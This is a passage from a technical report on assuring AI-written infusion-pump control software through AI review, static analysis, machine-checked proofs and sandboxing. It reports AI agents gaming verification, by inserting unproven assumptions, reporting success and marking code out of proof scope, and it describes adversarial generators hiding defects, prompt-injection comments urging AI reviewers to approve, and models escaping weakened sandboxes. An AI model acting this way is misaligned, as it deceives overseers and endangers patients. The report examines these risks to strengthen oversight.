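Larger models can reject fewer correct programs. In a smaller comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, before any correction of the labels, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Permission to run code helped less than one might expect. A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra accepted none of 157 defective programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it issued commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it did not test whether the original worked.

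These rates may not apply to control software, for several reasons. Farrag's programs are short, self-contained functions that take an input, return an answer and stop, and each has a written requirement beside it. A pump controller runs for days, and its behavior depends on earlier key presses, alarms and messages, on timing, and on hardware that a reviewer can't see in the source.

Defects A and C both depend on such a history, and the requirement may never mention the case that causes defect B, the mixed-up orders. An extra network connection, as in defect D, might seem odd to an AI reviewer, but Farrag's reviewers judged whether programs gave the required results, not whether they did anything else.

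A study that Farrag cites comes a little closer to such equipment. In *RTLReview-Bench* (2026), twelve models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the defective modules, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model. The low miss rate thus seems to extend beyond Python and Java.

### Shared blind spots

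The miss rates of two AI reviewers can be multiplied to get their combined miss rate only if the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss a defect that the first one missed. If that condition holds and each reviewer misses 0.8% of defects, the first would accept 800 of 100,000 defective changes, and the second would accept about six of those 800.

Let m be the share of defects that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same defects. The share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). With m = 0.008 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 0.4%, or 403 of the 100,000 defective changes. The second reviewer then catches only about half of the defects that the first missed, whereas an independent one would catch more than 99%. When m is small, the benefit of a second reviewer depends almost entirely on ρ,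 which neither Farrag nor Xiang and colleagues report.

ρ is likely to be well above zero. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code. Two reviewers who read the same faulty requirement will both accept a program that meets it. Some defects are hard for both people and models to see, so human reviewers share blind spots too.

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may also miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to produce. A model's review of its own work still has some value. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Codex repaired 21 of the 33 programs it had got wrong, and Claude repaired 26 of them. Of the 10 programs that Claude got wrong, Claude and Codex each repaired 3, so a different model brought no advantage there, though 10 programs is a very small sample. Using another vendor's model is therefore a weak substitute for the independent verification that regulators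 demand of critical software.

AI review is less reliable if the model that wrote the code may be adversarial. If a model hides a defect on purpose, a second copy of it reviewing the code might deliberately overlook the defect. Even a different model is open to prompt injection. A comment in the code could contain an instruction for an AI reviewer to approve the change, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. A human reviewer would find such a comment suspicious.

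### The dispute over ending human review

Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring people to review every change. On this view, agents can already serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing conventions and spreading knowledge of the code, and do so faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus regards the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, as a dead end. AI-written code looks plausible and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny, and the review queue grows as agents write code faster.

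Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and produce a record of test coverage, security scans and its reasoning. People would review the change if the agent was unsure or the change was risky. They would also make the final decisions on new architecture and on regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. The pump controller clearly falls under that exception.

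The second half of Monperrus's argument has good support. A study by He and colleagues found much the same thing: reviewers each had twice the load and approved more changes without comment. The first half is weaker, because Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on how well agents repair bugs in a benchmark, which is a different task from noticing that a change is wrong. Crupi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about replacing people, though they used a much older model. Farrag's results are more favourable to Monperrus, at least for short programs.

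Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. Farrag's data contradict this. In 167 cases, a reviewer rejected a correct program and then judged it again. The reviewer accepted the program the second time in 28 of those cases.

Monperrus proposes having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to approve it before it is merged, to reduce the risk of missing a defect. Each additional reviewer can also reject correct code. If three reviewers each wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct changes, independently of one another, they would block almost 17%. Reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes would block fewer correct changes, but they would also catch fewer of the defects that the first reviewer missed.

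The exception for regulated code fits poorly with the rest of Monperrus's argument. If human review of AI-written code provides no real assurance, it provides none for code in a medical device either. Monperrus keeps human reviewers for regulated code because the law requires a responsible person, but assigning responsibility does little to protect patients. A better reason to keep them would be that people notice some things that agents miss. Crupi and colleagues found this for ChatGPT-4 Turbo, but nobody seems to have shown whether it still holds for current models reviewing control software.

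Some developers already release AI-written code that they rarely read. The essay *Software 2.0* describes one such program, which splits a computer command into its parts so that an AI assistant can tell whether its user has already approved commands of that kind. A mistake could let the assistant run a command the user never approved. According to the essay, it is reasonable not to read the code when the task is narrow, the results are easy to check, and feedback arrives quickly. The program's developers test it on thousands of example commands in under a minute and turn every failure in use into a new test. The essay recommends that people still read AI-written code for most other software.

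A pump controller might meet the first condition and, with a good simulator, part of the second. It can't safely meet the third in the same way, because a failure in use may mean a patient has received the wrong dose.

### Who answers for code that nobody has read

In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) began with a worry many programmers share, that nobody can know code is correct without reading it, but concluded that this was partly habit, since reading never caught every mistake either. Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, had announced in July 2026 that he would rely on tests and quality checks instead of reading agents' code, though he later retreated from part of this approach. Seemann sees no barrier in principle to a process run entirely by AI systems. It would have to be better than the human process but not perfect, and Seemann does not claim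 that it is better yet.

Even a better process would sometimes release a serious defect. Seemann separates errors that a company can put right afterwards, such as a wrongly calculated discount, from those it can't. An example of the second kind is the timing error in the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. If a developer told the court after such an accident that the AI system wrote the bug, Seemann imagines the judge replying that a court can't send a language model to prison and that the developer signed off the release.

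That would make the person who signs answerable even if they have read none of the code. Seemann expects people to take that risk anyway, and compares it with self-driving cars. In June 2026 the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system on the condition that the driver remains responsible and pays attention. A driver can watch the road and brake, but the engineer who signed a pump's release cannot watch or stop the pump once it is running on a ward. So either the engineer must have grounds for signing beforehand, or something in the pump must be able to stop it.

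## Static analysis and machine-checked proof

An engineer who has to sign off a pump controller without reading all of its code can use static analysis, in which another program examines the code without running it. Tests cover only the runs that somebody tries, but static analysis can support conclusions about every possible run. These range from modest ones, such as that the code never uses a forbidden construct, to strong ones, such as that the motor always runs at the ordered rate. The strong example requires somebody to state precisely what "ordered rate" means.

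### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever divides by zero, rather than how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) uses a short C program to show that no function can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. If such a function existed, a program could call it on itself and do the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The function's answer would therefore be wrong either way.

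A perfect detector of division by zero cannot exist either, because it could be used to decide whether any given program stops. One could replace the program's divisions with harmless equivalents and insert a division by zero just before each point where the program stops. The new program would divide by zero exactly when the original stops.

The theorem rules out a method that gives a correct yes or no for every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs and tools that sometimes return "don't know". The eBPF verifier rejects any program it cannot decide on, including some harmless ones. These rejections are less of a nuisance when an AI system writes the code, since it can keep rewriting a program until the verifier accepts it.

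### Rule checkers

A rule checker takes source code and the compiler's settings and lists the places where the code breaks a coding standard. The best-known standard for critical software is MISRA C, which the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association first published in 1998 for cars. It limits programmers to a safer subset of C.

An amended version of the 2012 edition has 158 rules that depend only on the code and the compiler. Bagnara and colleagues report that 121 of them are decidable, because they concern things like types, names and syntax. The other 37 depend on what happens when the program runs, such as the rule against reading a variable before it has been set. A tool that checks these 37 has to raise some false alarms or miss some violations, and Bagnara and colleagues consider tools that miss violations unsuitable for safety work.

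For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots to write C++ checksum code that complied fully with MISRA C++. A checker found 13 violations in DeepSeek's program, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's. These models are now old, and each program came from a single prompt. Twelve of ChatGPT's violations came from one line of test data, and DeepSeek's program, which had the fewest violations, did not compile. ChatGPT corrected a violation when Umer pointed it out, so an agent that can run the checker itself should be able to remove most violations.

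A clean report would still say little about patients. A controller can obey every MISRA rule and pump 50 mL/h after an occlusion alarm.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyses all of a program's possible runs at once by replacing exact values with descriptions of them. A simple analyser might record only whether each number is zero. It could determine that zero plus zero is zero, but not whether the sum of two non-zero numbers is zero, since 3 + (−3) is zero and 3 + 3 is not.

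More useful analysers track ranges. If one branch of the pump's code sets a rate between 0 and 20 mL/h and another sets 50, the analyser records a range of 0 to 50 where the branches meet. The true rate always lies inside the recorded range, so if that range is within the device limit, the analyser has proved that every run stays within the limit. An analyser with this property is called sound, which means it misses none of the errors it is designed to find.

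Sound analysers raise false alarms because their descriptions of a program's possible values lose information. Suppose a rate lies between 1 and 20 and the program subtracts it from itself. The result is always 0, but an analyser that tracks only ranges records −19 to 19. If the program then adds 1 and divides by the result, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

The Astrée analyser checks C programs in embedded systems for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflows, divisions by zero and reads beyond the end of an array. Monniaux reports in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* that it analysed two aircraft flight-control programs without a false alarm, one of 70,000 lines in 1 hour and one of 380,000 lines in 10.5 hours.

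Astrée's developers adapted the analyser to one family of Airbus programs until no false alarms remained, as *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) explains. In other projects, developers may have to add many annotations by hand, which *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) describes as intensive work even for people who understand the method well. An AI code generator whose programming style changes with each version could bring the false alarms back.

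Astrée would not check for defect A by default, because pumping too fast is not a run-time error. It would find the defect if an engineer added an assertion that the rate never exceeds 20 mL/h. That assertion would not catch defect B, the mixed-up orders, because the rate stays within the limit.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker tests whether a program can break a given property within a set number of steps, k. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the method. The tool unrolls the program k times and writes a formula that is true only if some run breaks the property within those steps. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds any, they form a counterexample, a concrete run that an engineer can replay. If none exist, the property holds for k steps.

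The check covers only the first k rounds of the program's main loop. If the pump controller runs that loop once a second and k is 60, the result covers the first minute of an infusion. An extension called k-induction can sometimes remove this limit by proving that the property holds for the first k rounds and that any k rounds in a row that satisfy it are followed by another that does.

Somebody still has to supply the property to be checked, and AI-written code seldom comes with one. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents propose a contract for each function and a model checker tests it. One example is a function that reads four bytes without checking that they exist, which is safe only if every caller checks first. The model checker finds a failing input, an agent adds the missing condition to the contract, and the model checker must then confirm that the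 known callers satisfy it. Without that last step, an agent could hide a real bug by declaring the inputs that trigger it invalid.

The system reported 43 possible bugs in VibeOS, a 15,000-line operating system written largely with AI help, and manual review confirmed 21. The analysis cost roughly $90 in model fees. Sun and colleagues also submitted 42 fixes to the Linux kernel, and its maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026.

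The approach still misses some errors. In 29 Linux driver programs with a known reachable error, the model checker CBMC found 10 errors alone and 18 with the agents' help. Another checker, ESBMC, wrongly reported one of the 29 programs as safe. On VibeOS, a rival AI tool found six cases in which a function broke its documented behaviour, for instance by reporting success after a failure. Sun and colleagues' system confirmed no errors of that kind.

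### Proving a contract

Deductive proof checks code against a contract for each procedure. The contract's precondition must be true when the procedure starts, and its postcondition must be true when the procedure finishes. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language designed for such proofs. Its tool, GNATprove, turns the code and contracts into proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to meet its contracts. It then passes these to solvers.

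Jean (2025), in *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, used SPARK on a prototype of a real syringe pump, the T34, and proved a contract for its flow rate. A similar contract for the invented pump might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
Set_Rate (Ordered, Alarm_Cleared) gives Commanded
   Precondition:   0 < Ordered and Ordered <= 20
   Postcondition:  Commanded = Ordered

   if Alarm_Cleared then
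      Commanded := 50
   else
      Commanded := Ordered
```

The tool takes each path through the code and replaces "Commanded" in the postcondition with the value that the path gives it. Without an alarm, the obligation is:

if 0 < Ordered ≤ 20, then Ordered = Ordered.

That is always true. After a cleared alarm, the obligation is:

if 0 < Ordered ≤ 20, then 50 = Ordered.

The solver searches for a permitted order that makes this obligation false. Any permitted order does, for example 5, so the proof fails and the engineer learns which path caused the failure. If the alarm branch used Ordered instead of 50, both obligations would be true for every permitted order.

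The proof would also catch alarm code that always sets the rate to 5 mL/h just to pass a test, because the obligation 5 = Ordered is false for an order of 2. But an obligation can fail on correct code if the contract lacks a condition or the solver is not powerful enough to prove it.

The same contract would miss the pump's other defects. With defect B, the procedure could receive the wrong order and still match it exactly. The contract would also miss defects C and D, as would any check on individual motor commands. Engineers could write contracts against all three defects, but only if they anticipated them.

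### Contracts that say almost nothing

A verifier accepts a procedure if, for every permitted input, the procedure either produces a permitted output or never finishes. Any code passes if the precondition is impossible, such as an order both above and below 20 mL/h, because there are no inputs to check. Any code also passes if the postcondition is always true, such as Commanded = Commanded. Both kinds of contract are called vacuous. A machine can detect them by trying to prove that the precondition is impossible or the postcondition is always true. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses such a probe to rule out impossible preconditions.

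*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems write contracts that are too weak. For 762 tasks, five models, including the now old GPT-4o, produced 13,716 files, each with a Rust program, a contract and a supporting proof for the verifier Verus. Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the required function. Wang and colleagues checked these for vacuous contracts, ran them against sample inputs and outputs, and compared each contract with a reference contract.

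Of the accepted contracts, 104 (1.5%) were vacuous, but only 42.3% of the accepted artifacts passed all three checks. Incomplete contracts are a more common problem than vacuous ones. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written contract required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so it would allow [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. For the pump, a postcondition that the rate lies between 0 and 50 mL/h would have the same weakness, and the verifier would accept defect A.

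The other 57.7% are not all wrong. For more than half of the artifacts that failed a check, the only evidence against them was that Verus could not prove some part of the match with the reference. Reviewers also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 references that looked suspicious. Sample cases, however, are a weak substitute for comparison. Of the artifacts that passed every available case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

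The share of a generator's output that a verifier accepts is a poor measure of the generator, because a verifier also accepts postconditions that are always true and so don't constrain the code. With GPT-4o, one method of prompting and repair got 77.0% of tasks accepted and another got 73.4%, but about 13% of the first method's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of the second's.

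Omitting a precondition from a contract causes false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that finds a number's largest prime factor. An AI-written contract did not require the number to be greater than 1, so a verifier reported the correct function as faulty for the input 1.

### AI systems that write the code and the proof

Proof used to take too much labor for most software, and AI systems have greatly reduced that labor. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write cryptographic and network software in SPARK. The collection has about 78,000 lines, nearly all AI-written, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. One component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one.

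For most of the larger components, the proofs show only that no run-time errors can occur, not that the software works as intended. In the part that sets up secure remote logins, the agent put two values in the wrong order when it derived the encryption keys. No contract specified the order, so every proof obligation still held, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the software against another implementation.

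The agent also cheated by inserting statements that made the prover assume obligations the agent could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began marking code as outside the scope of the proof. Banning that entirely would not work, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside. In the pump, defect D could easily go undetected in such code.

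Larger projects are harder to prove completely. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the specifications of 43 software projects and 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, though newer models may well do better. For 14% of the specifications this agent failed to meet, the graders had rejected its work for cheating. In a few projects, agents replaced a fast algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct.

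A proof may not cover a program's speed. *AxDafny* (2026) tested proved programs on competition problems, and most of the failures came from exceeding resource limits, because the contracts covered results but not running time. A pump controller that computes the right rate too late is still faulty, so its timing needs separate evidence.

### What a proof assumes

A proof assumes that the specification is right, so people still have to check the specification. Checking it is usually less work than reading the code, but if the generator also writes the specification, somebody has to read it as carefully as they would have read the program.

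seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel, and that the prover itself is correct. The developers think an error in the prover is much less likely to cause trouble than a failure of the other assumptions.

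Most proofs also assume that the compiler is correct. Philipp's proofs do, because they cover the SPARK source, which an unverified compiler translates into machine code. Sewell, Myreen and Klein set out to remove this assumption in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (2018) by checking the compiler's output against the C code. An automatic tool now does this for seL4 on some processors.

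Another option is to prove the compiler correct, which AI can also help with. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for a compiler in about 96 hours. The main theorem covers programs that terminate, but a pump's main loop is meant to keep running.

Finally, the pump has to run the same machine code that the proof covers. A manufacturer can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed file with that of the verified one, but then everyone also has to trust the component that makes the comparison.

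### Proof against an adversarial generator

Hu and colleagues argue that proof does not work in practice against an adversarial code generator. The generator need not supply a proof, no model of real hardware is complete, few compilers are verified, and regenerated machine code rarely comes with anything linking it to a proof.

These objections differ in strength. A missing proof is easy to notice, and the manufacturer can refuse to install the code. The manufacturer can also compile the verified source itself instead of accepting machine code from the generator. Flaws in the compiler and the hardware model are harder to deal with, because an adversary can look for a program that has a valid proof but triggers a compiler bug or uses hardware behaviour that the model omits, whereas an honest mistake would do this only by chance.

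Defenders of proof can reply that these gaps lie in current practice rather than in proof itself. Hu and colleagues concede that verifying a system all the way down to the machine would close them. seL4 comes fairly close to this. Its developers say that researchers have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management separately, and that combining everything in one proof is difficult but possible.

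Even then, the guarantee would hold only while the machine behaved as modelled. The seL4 developers note that their predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory, and something similar is suspected of causing the A320's sudden descent. A fully verified pump could therefore do without run-time checks against bad code, but it would still need protection against failing hardware.

The other difficulty is the amount of work a proof takes. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and more than 500,000 lines of proof. That work is easier to justify for a kernel that many products share than for a controller that a generator rewrites for every hospital. AI-written proofs may change this, but for now it makes sense to reserve the most thorough proofs for the parts that stay the same, such as the kernel that confines the controller or a small monitor that checks it at run time.

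## Sandboxes that limit what a program can reach

A kernel that confines the pump controller guarantees that the controller can reach only what the system has given it, whatever code it runs.

A running program has few ways to affect anything else. It can read or write a memory address, jump to another instruction, or call the operating system for services such as opening a file or sending a network message. On many small processors, devices appear as memory addresses, and a program drives a motor by writing a number to one of them. Limiting the addresses a program can use and the calls it can make therefore limits everything it can reach.

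### Forcing every address into one region

The operating system gives each process its own map of memory, and the processor's hardware blocks access to any address outside that map. But switching between processes is slow. On a Pixel 7 phone, it takes about 6,800 nanoseconds, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary function call, according to Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, showed how to confine a program without a separate process by adding instructions to the program itself.

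McCamant and Morrisett (2005), in *Efficient, Verifiable Binary Sandboxing for a CISC Architecture*, give an example in which a program may use the 16 megabytes from address da000000 to address daffffff. These are hexadecimal numbers, whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f. Every address in the region starts with "da". Before each write, the added instructions clear the first two digits of the address and put "da" in their place:

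| Address the program computes | First two digits cleared | "da" inserted |
|---|---|---|
| da000010 | 00000010 | da000010 |
| 12345678 | 00345678 | da345678 |

A permitted address stays the same and a forbidden one becomes an address inside the region, so no address the program computes can lead outside it.

A program might skip this step, known as masking, by jumping straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserve a register, one of the processor's few internal storage slots, for masked addresses. Only the added instructions can change this register, and every write that needs masking has to use it, so even if the program skips the masking, the register still holds an address that starts with "da".

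Masking redirects a bad address without reporting it. In the pump, a stray write could overwrite the controller's own stored rate, and the controller would keep using the wrong number. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks whether each address is in the region and stops the program if it isn't. This version adds four instructions instead of two, but a medical device should probably use it anyway, because a stop can set off an alarm.

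### Why the guarantee covers code nobody has read

*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) brings the method to modern ARM processors. The system, LFI, gives each program a 4-gigabyte region and often masks an address within the same instruction that uses it. A compiler tool inserts the masking, but nobody has to trust the compiler, because a separate verifier reads the machine code before it runs and rejects any program that contains an instruction outside an approved list. The core of the verifier is about 300 lines, though it relies on a larger program to decode the instructions.

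Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, proved that this check is enough. They wrote down a condition, I, on the processor's registers. It requires, for example, that the register holding the start of the region never changes. For every approved instruction, an automatic solver then established the following:

If I holds before the instruction, no access outside the region succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or I still holds.

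The program starts in a state where I holds, so I still holds after any number of instructions in any order. The argument depends on nothing about the program except that all its instructions are on the list, so it works equally well for a program that nobody has read and for one whose author wanted it to escape.

An ARM instruction is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible ones. Sotoudeh and Yedidia went through them all and tested each one the verifier accepts, which took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine. They found no bugs in the verifier, although earlier versions had accepted instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways. The proof assumes that LFI's runtime is correct. The runtime loads programs and handles their requests for files or network access, so it must be trusted along with the verifier and the processor.

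The compiler toolkit LLVM now supports LFI on both ARM and Intel-type processors, but its documentation lists memory-access masking on Intel-type processors as not yet implemented. A manufacturer therefore has to check which protections its version includes.

### WebAssembly and explicit permissions

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that originated in web browsers. A WebAssembly engine checks a program's types and compiles it into machine code that stays within the program's own memory. The sandbox therefore depends on the compiler being correct, unless a separate tool checks its output. Yedidia puts Cranelift, a compiler for WebAssembly, at about 200,000 lines of code, and LLVM, which some faster engines use, at more than two million.

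A program needs to reach more than its own memory to be useful, so the host (the software that runs the engine) supplies functions for it to call. WASI, a standard set of such functions, uses capabilities, which are permissions that the host grants explicitly. A component without a network import cannot open a network connection, even if the host process can. An ordinary program, by contrast, usually starts with all the permissions of the user who runs it.

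This guarantee has little to do with correctness. Wasmtime is a widely used WebAssembly engine, and its *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies any escape from the sandbox as a vulnerability, including access to files outside the permitted directories, but not a bug that makes the engine compute an incorrect value. Even in a sandbox that no program can escape, a controller could still compute 50 mL/h instead of 5.

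### Checking a program before the kernel loads it

The eBPF verifier checks programs that run inside the Linux kernel, such as network traffic filters. It has to establish that each program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, *Keel*, 2026).

Like many static analysers, the verifier tracks ranges of values, and this makes it reject some safe programs. In one example, a program writes n bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n bytes after them. The second write can never pass the end of the buffer, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier records a range of 0 to 800 for each length separately, adds the ranges to get 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program.

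One proposed remedy is to let programmers supply a proof when the verifier can't decide whether a program is safe. The kernel then needs a proof checker, which becomes part of the code that must be trusted. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one such checker and showed that forged proofs could make it accept unsafe programs. Their replacement has its own machine-checked proof and is 1.3 times as fast.

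Programs that pass the verifier can still leak data. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine real bugs in such programs. One program exposed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory for each filename it handled. The verifier could check where the program put the data, but not where the filename ended. Developers have fixed eight of the nine.

### Virtual machines and partitions

A virtual machine confines a whole operating system and everything that runs on it. The processor translates each address twice, first with the guest operating system's map and then with the map of the hypervisor, the software underneath. Since the guest controls only the first map, it can't reach memory that the second leaves out. The trusted part is the hypervisor, the software that imitates devices for the guest, and the processor's support for virtual machines.

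Aircraft computers also have to divide time. ARINC 653 is an avionics standard for operating systems that run several applications on one computer. Each application has a partition with its own memory and fixed windows in a repeating schedule that engineers set in advance. Suppose the schedule lasts 100 milliseconds, with 20 for flight control, 50 for display software and 30 for maintenance software. If the display software gets stuck in a loop, the operating system takes the processor away after 50 milliseconds, and flight control still gets its 20. Car standards use the term "freedom from interference" for a similar property.

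The trusted part here includes the operating system, the clock, the memory hardware and the configuration tables. A mistake in a table could leave a correct application without enough processor time or give two applications the same memory.

The seL4 kernel also uses capabilities. The kernel stores them, and a program can use the ones it holds but can't forge new ones. Machine-checked proofs cover the kernel's enforcement of these permissions, so the evidence for its trusted part is unusually strong. Engineers still have to assign the right capabilities, because even a correct kernel will let the controller use the network if an engineer has given it access.

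### What isolation costs

Yedidia compared LFI with three WebAssembly engines on seven standard benchmark programs. The table shows how much longer the programs took than without a sandbox:

| System | Cloud server | Apple M1 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| LFI | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| WAMR | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Wasm2c | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Wasmtime | 47.0% | 67.1% |

Yedidia built LFI, and newer versions of the engines have since come out. Wasm2c's overhead fell to about 16% with changes that break the WebAssembly standard's rules on errors. Yedidia and Garfinkel later measured overheads of 6.9% for LFI on ARM and 7.1% on Intel-type processors. Confining only writes and jumps added 1.6% overhead on ARM, but this lets a program read outside its region, so it would be a poor choice for a device that holds patient records.

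Virtual machines slow computation only modestly, and Yedidia considers LFI's overhead comparable. The two differ more in how long it takes to cross the sandbox boundary. On the Pixel 7, a call into an LFI sandbox took 23 nanoseconds, while a switch between processes took about 300 times as long. That difference matters a great deal for a browser that calls a sandboxed image decoder thousands of times a second, but the pump sends only one command a second. Two process switches per command would take about 14 microseconds on the phone, or 0.0014% of the available time, and about 0.14% on a processor 100 times slower. A pump manufacturer can therefore choose a design for the strength of its trusted part and largely ignore the speed of crossings.

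Averages are also a weak guide for software with deadlines. LFI's worst benchmark on the laptop ran 17% slower. Engineers would have to measure or bound the worst case for their own controller.

### How often isolation needs repair

In April 2026 the Wasmtime developers published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two described critical flaws that could let a program escape the sandbox. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that the developers found 11 of the 12 flaws themselves, in a three-week search with AI tools. The search found no new security flaws after the second week.

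One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift's rules for generating ARM machine code. Researchers had formally verified those rules, but nobody had updated their model to cover a later change that introduced the flaw. Once the team updated the model, verification found the bug. As with a controller, evidence about a sandbox applies only to the version that was checked.

The number of advisories probably jumped more because the search improved than because the software got worse, and the search has made Wasmtime safer. But attackers can search with similar tools, and a pump used for fifteen years without updates would keep every flaw discovered in that time.

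The Linux kernel's record is longer. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 vulnerabilities in eBPF and its official tools from 2016 to 2025, about 277 a year. Most of the entries come from fixes in the kernel's own history, and only 7% from the public vulnerability database, so the total is not a count of successful attacks. Of these vulnerabilities, 520 were in the verifier, 222 in the compiler that translates accepted programs, and 1,851 in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that accepted programs call. Even a perfect verifier would therefore have left about 80% of the recorded vulnerabilities.

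### Influence through shared hardware

Programs that can't access each other's memory may still share a cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If one program fills the cache, another slows down, so a program can learn something about what the other is doing by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre attacks exploit the traces left in the cache by instructions that a processor starts on a guess and later abandons. Yedidia argues that LFI's design prevents a program from using the processor's wrong guesses about its own code to read outside the sandbox. Stopping attacks that manipulate the processor's guesses in another sandbox, or in the runtime, requires further protection from the hardware.

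For a pump, a late command may be more dangerous than a leaked secret. Fixed time windows help prevent delays when all partitions take turns on one processor core. On a chip with several cores, a program on one core can still slow a program on another by heavily using the memory they share. The seL4 proofs about information leaks don't cover timing.

A program confined to its own memory can still exhaust the processor, storage or network, so engineers have to limit its use of those too. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) warns that some WebAssembly runtimes have vulnerable interfaces that ordinary configuration settings can't protect.

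Direct memory access can bypass these barriers. Devices such as network cards can copy data to and from memory without involving the processor, so masking and process maps don't apply. A confined program that controls such a device could make it overwrite the kernel. The usual protection is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks the addresses devices use. Without an IOMMU or a separate guarantee about the devices, seL4's assumption that no device overwrites the kernel may be false.

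### Confining the agent and confining its code

A manufacturer that uses coding agents needs two sandboxes. One confines the agent while it works, to protect the developers' files, passwords and test results. The other confines the finished controller while it runs in the pump. A well-confined agent can still write a controller that contains defect D, the leak of patient records, and the agent's sandbox doesn't restrict the controller once it is running. In tests, AI models have also reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes.

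An AI agent is harder to confine because its needs change from task to task. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. Each request is reasonable, but carrying out both publishes a secret key that was in the file. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A sandbox without network access would prevent it, but the researchers expect users to switch it off quickly because their other work needs the network.

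The controller needs the same few things every day: the motor, the keypad, the alarm and the current order. Its permissions can therefore be a fixed list, and Adam and colleagues consider traditional sandboxes good at enforcing fixed rules of this kind. The agent should not be able to change the controller's sandbox or its list of permissions, or it could remove the limits on its own code.

### The pump in a sandbox

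If engineers give the pump controller access to those four things and no network, defect D has no effect, even if nobody finds the code responsible. This is true whether a developer left the connection in plain view or an attacker hid it in a library.

The pump still has to receive orders from the hospital, so a separate component must hold the network connection and pass each order to the controller. That component then has to be trusted too. If it also forwards the controller's log messages, those messages could carry patient records out of the hospital. The controller doesn't need patient records to run a motor, so it would be safer to keep them out of its reach as well.

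Defects A and B, the overdose after an alarm and the mixed-up orders, involve only the motor, which the controller has to use. The wrong commands go to the same address as the right ones. The engineers could stop defect A by adding a component that rejects any rate above 20 mL/h, but that component would have to check the value of each command, as a mediator does.

Defect C, in which the controller stops sending commands, requires no access. A fixed schedule can guarantee the controller some processor time every second, but it can't make the controller use that time to send a command.

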